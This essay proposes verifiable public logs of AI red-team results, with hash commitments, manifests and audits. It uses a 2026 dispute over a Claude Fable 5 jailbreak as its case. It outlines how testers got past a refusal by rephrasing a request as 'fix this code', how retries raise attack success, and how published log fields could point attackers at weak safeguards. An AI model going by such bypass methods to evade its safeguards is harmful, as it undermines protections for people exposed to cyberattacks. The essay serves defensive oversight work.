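# Verifiable public logs of AI red-team results without publishing harmful content

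## What a red-team log has to prove

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to learn whether someone could make it do what its developer means to prevent. The developer usually organises the attacks and reports the results in its own words. A verifiable red-team log would add a public list with one entry for each attempt and its outcome. Each entry would identify the exact version of the system, and outsiders could detect any later tampering, but the dangerous prompts and answers would stay private. In June 2026, a US government order took a widely used model offline over a test result that the public could not inspect. The dispute that followed is a good guide to what such a log would need to contain.

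### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Within days researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a system's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

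The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m., a formal order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

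Anthropic and the government described the finding differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic wrote that no tester had found one for Fable 5. The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner of both parties had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix it or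 withdraw the model, and that he refused. Amazon, which had run the tests, would not discuss the details.

Almost nobody else could check. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in its *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had sent her privately. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, plus new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris did not think this counted as a bypass. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues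 had not yet read the paper.

Anthropic later published comparative tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June. It reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June did not mention. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, they largely support the word "narrow", but Anthropic was testing its own case.

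Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

Accounts of how the episode ended also differ. Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that CAISI and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's changes not good enough and that further fixes followed. The same official says the government ran its own tests. Perhaps both accounts are true and concern different weeks, but readers have no record they can use to check.

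### Who attacks these systems, and how the results come out

Red-teaming came to AI from the military and computer security. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe four usual steps. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. In practice, the third step mostly means prompting the model repeatedly and adapting each prompt to the previous answer. The researchers argue that this is too narrow, since older kinds of red-teaming also examine the organisation around a system and the conditions of its use. A log of attempts has the same limit, because it can record how a model responded to prompts but very little about whether the company would have listened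 to the testers.

Developers red-team their models using their own staff, outside firms on contract, and programs that generate attacks. They also pay independent researchers to report flaws, often after the researchers sign confidentiality agreements. Government institutes take part too, chiefly CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic says the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its internal teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5. The work also continues after launch. AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI described this as a continuing collaboration not tied to a single release.

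The public sees a summary, usually in the system card that a developer publishes alongside a model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI states that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, repeat tests with jailbreaks from earlier periods, and new rounds of automated attacks. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for Sol.

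Failures fell from 41 in every hundred to 8.5, which is a large improvement if the test was fair. But nobody can tell from the percentage alone how many requests there were, who wrote them, or whether anyone dropped awkward cases. Suppose the set held 1,000 requests and the model refused 915. Deleting 50 of the 85 failures would raise the refusal rate from 91.5% to 96.3% (915 out of 950), and a reader couldn't tell from the new figure that anything was missing. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but an outsider can't rule it out.

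Larger numbers do not help much. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an Anthropic result from January 2026 in which 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so it is unclear what counted as an attempt. CNAS also notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic's claim that no tester found a universal jailbreak is consistent with this if AISI's technique was limited in scope, but the public cannot see how limited it was.

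### Hashes and signatures

One of the better public records of 12 June came from a blogger's script. Willison (2026) published its output in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a post that takes its title from Anthropic's statement. The script sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute and recorded the result. Attempt 36 succeeded just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and attempt 37 failed at 9:59. Unlike a bare refusal rate, the log shows the number, time and result of each attempt. But it is plain text on Willison's own site, so he could change it without leaving a trace.

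A hash function deals with part of that problem. It takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest edit gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct two files that share a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal digits, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If Willison had sent the hash of his log that night to someone he did not control, anyone could now hash the file again and compare the two hashes to see whether the log, including attempt 37, had been edited since.

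The hash also contains no readable text, so a tester can use it to commit to the exact wording of a dangerous prompt without publishing the prompt. If the text is short or predictable, an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. To prevent this, the tester adds a nonce, a secret random number, to the text before hashing it.

A digital signature ties a file to its signer, who holds two linked keys, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a tester signs a file that reads "Fable 5, attempt 12, outcome: success" and someone later changes "success" to "refused", the hash changes, the old signature no longer matches, and nobody without the tester's private key can make a valid new one.

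A developer's signature on a log entry doesn't prove that the entry is true or that it was written on its stated date. The developer could write an entry next month, backdate it and sign it, and the signature would still be valid. Most of the mechanisms in a verifiable log exist to address these two problems.

### Six questions for a log

Anyone who reads an entry after a quarrel like the one over Fable 5 would want to settle the following.

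1. Did anyone change the entry? Moussouris mentions planted flaws as well as known ones, Anthropic's first statement mentions only known ones, and its second adds the exploit code. These may be innocent differences of emphasis. If the testers had published a commitment (a value, normally a hash with a nonce, that fixes a hidden text now so that someone can reveal and check it later), a person with access to the paper could at least confirm that it was the original.

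2. When did the entry come into being? Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Nolan passes on a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, so the order of events mattered. A typed date proves nothing. A transparency log, which is a public list that only ever grows and in which outsiders can detect any deletion, shows that an entry existed by a certain moment. It cannot show that the tester did not sit on the result for a month beforehand.

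3. Which system did the tester attack? "Fable 5" in June and "Fable 5" in July had different classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it, so the reply may not come from Fable 5 at all. OpenAI can make Astra's refusals more conservative for users it flags as high risk, which means that two testers with the same prompt may see different behaviour. A product name is therefore too vague. The entry needs a system manifest, a signed list of hashes for the weights, safeguards, system prompt and settings. To show that the listed software really ran, a developer can use an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can issue a signed statement of what it is running.

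4. Is anything missing? In June the parties did not even agree on how many findings there were. Anthropic understood that one potential jailbreak had gone to the government. Axios reported calls to officials from at least five companies besides Amazon, and CNAS wrote of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies. SecurityWeek covered yet another alleged jailbreak from launch week, which Anthropic also disputed. This is probably the hardest of the six, because no hash can reveal an entry that nobody wrote. The best available answer is procedural: developers register tests before they know the results, and someone else keeps a count to compare with the log.

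5. Is the grade true? Part of this is plain fact, namely whether the model gave the answer on record. Outsiders can open a random sample of the sealed records and look. Enclaves can vouch for a whole run, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The rest is judgement. Amazon's researchers presented the behaviour as a bypass, Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic called it a borderline case within a safety margin that it had made wide on purpose. No cryptography settles that. A grading rule fixed in advance would narrow the disagreement, and Anthropic has begun to draft a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

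6. Does the entry itself help an attacker? In this case the crucial words were mild enough for a headline in Fortune. Many successful prompts are nothing like that. Sealing keeps the text out of sight, but a bare "success" against a named version, in a named category of harm, still shows attackers where to dig. Broad categories and delayed publication reduce the leak, and access rules decide who may ever see the rest.

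### Who does what

Six roles recur in any such scheme. The table sets each beside whoever came nearest to filling it in June 2026.

| Role | Task | Nearest equivalent in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and publishes its manifest | Anthropic |
| Tester | Makes the attempts and signs the results | Amazon's researchers |
| Log operator | Adds entries and signs checkpoints, which state the log's size and overall hash at one moment | Nobody |
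| Witness | Countersigns a checkpoint after checking that the log has only grown | Nobody |
| Monitor | Reads the entries and looks for wrong or missing ones | Willison, for one evening |
| Auditor | Opens some sealed records under confidentiality and compares them with the entries | Moussouris; CAISI and the National Security Agency |

One organisation can hold more than one role. A developer might test its own model and even operate the log, as long as the witnesses are independent, because independent witnesses would refuse to countersign a log with rewritten entries. Witnesses are also easy to find, since they only compare hashes, never see a prompt, and don't need to know anything about AI.

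Auditors are hard to appoint because they need technical skill, access to dangerous material and the trust of people who already distrust each other. Moussouris had the skill and could read the paper, but she had no independent commitment to compare it with, and it was Anthropic that had asked her. Kahn repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggests that choosing her inflamed the dispute because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That objection would have carried less weight if both sides had agreed on an auditor before Amazon ran its first prompt.

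## What each entry records and which system it describes

Everyone involved also has to agree on what an entry contains before a tester sends the first prompt. In an invented example, a developer called Example Labs hires an outside firm to attack its model, Example-3. Baking bread stands in for a cyberattack that the model must not explain, so "Tell me how to bake bread" counts as a dangerous prompt.

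### What counts as one attempt

The firm could send a single message, hold a conversation of twenty messages, let the model work for an hour as an agent with tools, or run a campaign that retries one idea hundreds of times. The reported success rate depends on which of these counts as one attempt. Suppose a tester runs a campaign of ten conversations, each twenty messages long, and a single message gets the bread recipe. The success rate is 0.5% per message, 10% per conversation and 100% per campaign. All three figures are correct, but a developer would probably prefer to publish the lowest.

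Retries have a similar effect. If a prompt works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who scripts 100 tries has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once.

The most workable unit for an entry is probably one conversation or one agent run, from a clean start to a stopping point that the tester fixed in advance, such as 30 messages or one hour. The entry gives the number of messages and a campaign number that links it to the retries. If the tester rewinds a conversation to message 12 and tries different wording from there, the new branch is a new attempt that points back to its parent. Without that rule, a tester could record twenty rewinds as one uninterrupted conversation. Automated attacks produce many entries this way, but at a kilobyte each, the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's January 2026 result would take up only about 200 megabytes.

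### Grading the outcome

Each attempt gets one of five outcomes. *Refused* means the model itself declined, and *blocked* means a classifier or another safeguard stopped the exchange. *Partial success* and *success* depend on how much of the forbidden content the tester obtained. *Error* covers crashes and timeouts. Errors stay in the log because an auditor may want to check that nobody hid a success by recording it as an error.

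A fallback model may answer after a block, as Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5. If its reply contains the bread recipe, the block didn't keep the recipe from the tester. So the grade should describe the reply the tester received, and a separate field should name the model that wrote it.

Entries need a rule for scoring partial success. *JADES* (2025) describes an automated grader that splits the harmful question into sub-questions, checks whether the answer addresses each one, and calculates an overall score. If the question were how to bake bread, the sub-questions might cover ingredients, proportions, rising time and oven temperature. An answer that got only the ingredients and temperature right would score two out of four.

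Whether 50% counts as a success depends on convention. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the rulebook of a programme that pays for jailbreaks, sets a pass mark of 70% for one of its weighted checklists. Example Labs could use the same mark for success and call anything lower a partial success. A rambling answer with no useful content fits none of the five outcomes well. The cautious choice is to record it as a partial success with a score near zero.

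The entry should also identify the grader, including whether it is a person or a program, the version if it is a program, and who employs or runs it. If two graders disagree, the entry should keep both grades, because an average would hide the disagreement.

### Harm categories and the severity scale

A red-team success matters more in some categories than in others. In early July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware. High-risk dual use covers work such as exploit development, which security professionals do every day but is just as useful to criminals. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and patching.

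Anthropic intends to block the first two categories. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin. An entry that reads "cyber, success" could therefore mean working ransomware or a routine scan that the safety margin failed to block, so the log needs to record the category to distinguish them.

The same post describes the shared severity scale, which Anthropic calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The draft scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

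- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
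- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with other open findings, but can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a basic database attack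 of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In each version of the example, a jailbroken model behaves the same way and finds the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when, by assumption, no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak rates as more severe. Another is set today, when every scanner detects the flaw, and the level drops to CJS-0.

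A shared scale gives an official who reads "CJS-1" in one developer's log and "CJS-3" in another's at least a rough idea of which to worry about. The separate scores also let two assessors who differ by a level check whether they disagree about breadth or about how hard the technique is to find.

The rubric still leaves much to judgement, including which tools make up the baseline for capability gain. Amazon's finding would presumably rate at or near CJS-0 if measured against the weaker models in Anthropic's comparative tests. An official who thought that comparison unfair could use the same rubric and get a higher level.

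The scale also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which US federal policy recently dropped as the basis for repair deadlines. The newsletter points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to production systems. It also doubts that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation would be credible, and would prefer OWASP, a security non-profit, to host it. (The writer discloses being a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project.)

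Other scales use different criteria from Anthropic's. 0DIN, for example, ranks techniques from 0 to 10 partly by how many models and vendors they affect, which Anthropic's scale does not consider. A severe technique that works on only one model could rank high on Anthropic's scale and low on 0DIN's. A scale designed for cyber findings also can't rate biology findings. A log therefore needs to give the name and version of the scale next to each severity score.

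Another mismatch is that CJS rates techniques, while an entry describes one attempt. A single conversation doesn't show how many other tasks a technique works on. The simplest solution is to record severity in a separate, dated assessment entry, which an assessor adds later and links to every attempt that used the technique. When the baseline changes, as it did for Log4Shell, the assessor adds a new assessment and leaves the old one in place.

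### The worked entry

The remaining two fields are effort and time. The effort field should include both the hours spent finding the technique, counting failed tries in the same campaign, and the time it takes to repeat it. Both figures are needed because a tester may spend three weeks finding a phrase that anyone can paste in ten seconds. The time field should record when the attempt started and ended, which can differ a good deal from when the entry reached the log.

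The complete entry for the bread prompt could look like this.

| Field | Value | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt number | EX-0412 | At once |
| System manifest | M-07 | At once |
| Tester | Outside firm, signing key T-2 | At once |
| Test plan | Plan 17 | At once |
| Harm category | Cyber | At once (narrow category sealed) |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02 to 10:47 UTC | Week at once, exact time sealed |
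| Commitments | Two hashes, one for the delayed fields and one for the sealed record | At once |
| Unit and retries | One conversation of 14 messages; campaign 3, try 6 of 10 | Delayed |
| Outcome | Partial success, score 50% | Delayed |
| Grader | Program G-4, confirmed by one person at the outside firm, under rule R-2 | Delayed |
| Effort | 11 hours to find, under 10 minutes to repeat | Delayed, in broad bands |
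| Severity | CJS-2, in a linked assessment dated 28 September | Delayed |
| Sealed record | "Tell me how to bake bread", the whole conversation, the model's answers and the grader's notes | Auditors only |

The commitment to the delayed fields is there so that Example Labs cannot turn "partial success" into "refused" while the public waits.

### What harmless-looking fields give away

None of the delayed fields contains dangerous text, but together they can guide an attacker. Suppose Example Labs immediately published 1,000 attempts from one week, 25 in each of 40 narrow categories, and nine attempts succeeded in one category and almost none in the others. An attacker who had planned to spread 1,000 tries evenly would now use them all in the category where a professional succeeded 36% of the time. A low effort figure next to those successes would encourage the attacker further. Even the difference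 between "refused" and "blocked" shows the attacker which layer of defence to work around.

Fixes leak information too. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. If a new manifest changes one classifier two days after a cluster of successful red-team attacks, attackers get a similar clue, which is most useful while some customers still use the old version.

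Coarser categories are the easiest remedy. If Example Labs merges ten narrow categories into one broad one, the cluster might become 12 successes in 250 attempts, or 4.8%, which is much less useful to an attacker.

Delaying the publication of outcomes gives the developer time to repair faults. Example Labs might withhold outcomes for 90 days. The delay has to cover refusals as well as successful attacks, because if refusals were published immediately, readers could identify the successful attacks by checking which entries had no outcome. A fault that takes longer to repair might justify an extension, but only for the whole batch and with public notice.

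Batching means releasing a month's outcomes together, on a date fixed beforehand. It works only if each category in the batch has a reasonable number of entries, because a lone attempt is easy to single out. Publishing running totals can undo it. If Example Labs reports 12 successes to date one Monday and 21 the next, anyone can work out that nine were added that week.

These remedies make the log less useful to everyone else. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 three weeks after launch, so outcomes released after 90 days would have described a system that no longer existed. The argument for disclosure is weaker for jailbreaks of a hosted model than for software flaws. Anthropic's post repeats the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws does more good than harm because defenders learn what to fix, but a hospital that reads about a jailbreak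 can't patch Fable 5 and can at most stop using it.

### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

The worked entry identifies its system only as M-07. A hash of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would identify the model but not its safeguards. The hash could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which are one model under different safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened reduced-safeguard access in October. Two customers can therefore get different answers on the same day from models with the same weights.

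Safeguards also change while a system keeps the same name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch. A reader would learn little about the updated system from a biology entry from launch week. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic rightly put large-scale red-team results on earlier classifier versions under a separate heading from tests of the pre-release classifiers.

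Other settings also affect the results. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can make the model more or less cautious. A model with a tool for running code can carry out actions it could otherwise only describe. A higher temperature makes the choice of each word more random, so answers vary more, and someone who retries often enough may be more likely to get a rare bad one.

### Building the manifest

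Example Labs could build M-07 as follows.

1. Hash every weight file and list the file names with their hashes. A quantized copy, which stores the numbers less precisely to save memory, consists of different files and gets its own list.
2. Do the same for each classifier. Add the threshold at which it triggers and the fallback model that answers after a block. Anthropic can widen or narrow Fable 5's safety margin, and each setting would need its own manifest.
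3. Add the system prompt and the tools, with their versions and permissions. No hash can fix a live tool such as web search, so the manifest marks it as live, and the sealed record keeps a copy of what the tool returned.
4. Add the sampling settings (temperature, maximum length and so on) and the version of the software that runs the model.
5. Add the type of account, including any reduced safeguards.
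6. Write all of this in a fixed order and format, hash the result and sign it.

A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret can include a commitment to the prompt instead of a plain hash and open the commitment to an auditor later.

Tools for the first step already exist. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project digitally signs model files. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures. But Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that a signature on a finished file doesn't show how the model was made. Their framework, from Intel Labs, records that history.

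Atlas hashes every input and output file of stages such as data preparation and training. Each stage runs inside an enclave, and a key generated there signs a statement of the stage's inputs, operations and outputs. Each statement contains the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to its data. An append-only log holds the known-good hashes for comparison.

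In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. However, Spoczynski and colleagues ran those tests by fine-tuning BERT and a BGE reranker, which are very small by 2026 standards. They list support for GPU attestation as an unsolved problem and leave attacks on the deployed model out of scope. Atlas could supply much of a manifest, but the developer would still have to add the classifiers and settings in steps 2 to 5.

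### When a change calls for new tests

Any change to a listed item produces a new manifest automatically. Whether it also calls for new red-teaming depends on how much the system's behaviour has changed. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, examines models that keep updating their own weights after release, and argues that the size of the change in the weights is a poor guide. A large change may hardly affect the output, and a small one may affect it a lot. Nagaraj's alternative is to run both versions on a fixed set of reference prompts and add up how far the probabilities of the answers have moved:

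$$\delta = \sum_i \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a reference prompt, $y$ is a possible answer, and $\delta$ is zero if nothing has changed. Once the running total of $\delta$ passes a threshold, the developer logs a new state.

For red-teaming, a threshold on $\delta$ alone is a problem because it would not distinguish a tenfold rise in dangerous answers from a change of greeting. If the old version gives the bread recipe 1% of the time and the new version gives it 10% of the time, $\delta$ is about 0.07. It is also about 0.07 if a model that used to pick evenly between two harmless greetings now picks one of them 68% of the time.

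Example Labs would do better to keep a set of past attacks from its sealed records, rerun them after every change, and order full new tests if the success rate rises by more than a margin fixed in advance. New weights, a new tool or the removal of a safeguard should trigger full tests regardless, since old attacks may not expose a new weakness. For a reworded line in the system prompt, the rerun is probably enough. Each rerun should be compared with the last fully tested version, because many small changes can add up. Nagaraj cautions that the running total of these changes is not a reliable measure of the net change, and proves that measurements of any finite precision miss some changes to the weights.

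### Whether users get the logged system

If M-07 has a good record, a user of Example-3 would want to know whether M-07 is the system answering today. Example Labs could attach the manifest number to every reply. That would create a record of any false claim, but the user would still have to trust the company. Without attestation by an enclave, the user can only examine the replies for signs of which system produced them.

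Silent changes make it difficult to tell which system an entry describes. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a secondary source that cites press reports, states that Fable 5's classifier at first degraded answers to flagged requests without notice, and that the open handover of these requests to Opus 4.8 began on 11 June. If so, a tester on 10 June might have recorded a weak answer without realising that a safeguard had caused it.

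Resellers may also swap the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity and another 3 deviated substantially from the official model.

Comparing answers word for word does not work, because an honest server can give different answers to the same prompt. The differences come partly from deliberate randomness and partly from rounding. Computers round decimals, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one moment to the next, and the tiny difference that results can change one word and then the rest of the answer.

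So researchers compare distributions of answers. A model asked for a random number returns some numbers more often than others, and the most common ones differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these differences to test services. They wrote five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list and, for each model, collected 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source. To audit a suspect service, they send it each prompt 50 times, compare the counts with the stored ones using a chi-squared test, and combine the five results into one p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the two sources behaved identically.

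Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the other 15, giving 240 pairs. For most pairs, the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. That average is weak evidence of accuracy on honest services, because only one case in 16 was honest. A 5% rate of false accusations would lower it by just 0.3 percentage points.

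A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also make the test fail when the right model is answering, and the test alone can't distinguish this from a swapped model. Someone who recognises the five prompts can cheat by sending them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, in which a provider diverts only one request in ten and honest providers differ in their settings. It runs the claimed model locally, measures how improbable each returned answer is under that model, adjusts for temperature, and counts the answers that remain unusually improbable. With 200 requests, it detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model,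 it detected nothing. Two older tests, calibrated for the same honest variation, had no power in the main comparison. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Fable 5 or GPT-6.

For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) uses the model's tool choices instead of its words, and its test rejected all 630 mismatched pairs.

These methods all need a trusted reference, and the developer is the only source of one for its own service. The outside firm could avoid this dependence by collecting a set of answers in the same week as its attacks and adding them to M-07's manifest. A user who ran the same prompts in December and got a different pattern would have good reason to ask Example Labs what had changed.

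A matching pattern would be weaker evidence. A new cyber classifier doesn't affect how a model picks a colour, so Fable 5 would probably look identical on such a test before and after its suspension. The firm would need a second set of harmless prompts, close enough to the boundary that the classifier blocks some of them. Because the new classifier is stricter with ordinary coding requests, the share of these prompts it blocked would probably have risen when Fable 5 came back in July. The firm would have to keep some of these prompts secret and replace them from time to time, or the developer could give them special treatment.

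## Sealing dangerous prompts with hash commitments

The two hashes in entry EX-0412, one for the delayed fields and one for the sealed record, are public from the first day. An attacker who reads them should learn nothing about baking bread, and Example Labs should not be able to replace the conversation with a milder one later.

### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers have names for these two requirements. A commitment is *hiding* if the published value gives an outsider no practical help in finding the text behind it. It is *binding* if the person who published it can't find a different text that fits the same value. A hash function can provide both, as long as the committer adds a nonce:

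$$C = H(\text{nonce},\ \text{record})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $C$ is the commitment. For EX-0412, the procedure would go like this.

1. When the attempt ends, the outside firm saves the whole record as one file. Its software draws a random nonce of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
2. The software hashes the nonce and the file together. The firm signs the result, and Example Labs publishes it in the entry.
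3. The firm and Example Labs each store a copy of the file and the nonce.
4. Months later an auditor asks to see EX-0412, and one of them hands over both.
5. The auditor hashes them again and checks that the result matches the published value.

To cheat, Example Labs would need two records, say one graded "partial success" and one graded "refused", that give the same $C$. It could search for a match by hashing many versions of each record with different nonces. For a 256-bit hash, this takes roughly $2^{128}$ tries, which is far beyond any computer. But if the log printed only the first 12 hexadecimal digits of each hash, 17 million versions of each record would give a better-than-even chance of a match. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second could compute these hashes in under a tenth of a second.

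The nonce and the record also need a clear boundary, which a fixed nonce length provides. If the software joined them directly and allowed nonces of any length, a nonce of "12" with the record "3 successes" would give the same string as a nonce of "1" with the record "23 successes", and one commitment would have two valid openings.

### What a bare hash gives away

An attacker can quickly guess a prompt that was hashed without a nonce. Testers often start from jailbreak prompts already in circulation, which an attacker can also collect. At a billion hashes per second, hashing a list of ten million known prompts takes a hundredth of a second. If "Tell me how to bake bread" is on the list, the attacker finds the match. Once Example Labs publishes the outcome, the attacker also knows that this prompt, out of ten million, got a partial success against M-07.

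Prompts built from templates are not much safer. Ten thousand templates combined with 100,000 topics make a billion prompts, which an attacker can hash in one second. A bare hash of the whole 14-message conversation would be much harder to match by guessing, because the model's answers vary from run to run. But that protection is accidental, and it is lost if someone publishes a bare hash of the prompt alone.

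Larraia and Vaughan (2023) point out that a bare hash on a public ledger also lets anyone confirm whether leaked data is authentic. If a stranger posted a prompt on a forum and said it came from Example Labs' tests, readers could hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A match would confirm the leak, and Example Labs could do nothing about it.

A 256-bit nonce stops both. It has $2^{256}$ possible values, about $10^{77}$, and at a billion hashes per second a full search would take more than $10^{60}$ years, so even an attacker who has guessed the prompt correctly can't confirm the guess. The nonce must be random. If the software used the time of day in milliseconds, the nonce would have only 86.4 million possible values, and an attacker could test a suspected prompt against all of them in under a tenth of a second.

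Example Labs could publish an encrypted copy of the record instead of a hash, but that would be riskier. An encrypted copy contains the whole conversation, so anyone who later stole the key could read it. A 256-bit hash is far too short to contain a conversation, and a thief who steals the nonce can only test guesses about what it said. Some common ciphers are also not binding, because a cheat can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys.

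### Opening one field at a time

All the delayed fields in EX-0412 share one hash, so Example Labs has to open all of them or none. It may want to open them at different times, for example by publishing the outcome in December but holding back the effort figure until a fix is ready. A separate commitment for each field would allow this.

An internet standard for digital identity documents, *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), already works this way. It lets a person show an address to one checker and a birth date to another. The issuer gives each field its own random salt, the standard's word for the nonce, and hashes the salt, field name and value together. The issuer then lists the hashes in the document and signs it. To reveal the address, the holder hands over that field's salt, name and value. The checker hashes them and looks for the result in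 the signed list, without seeing the birth date.

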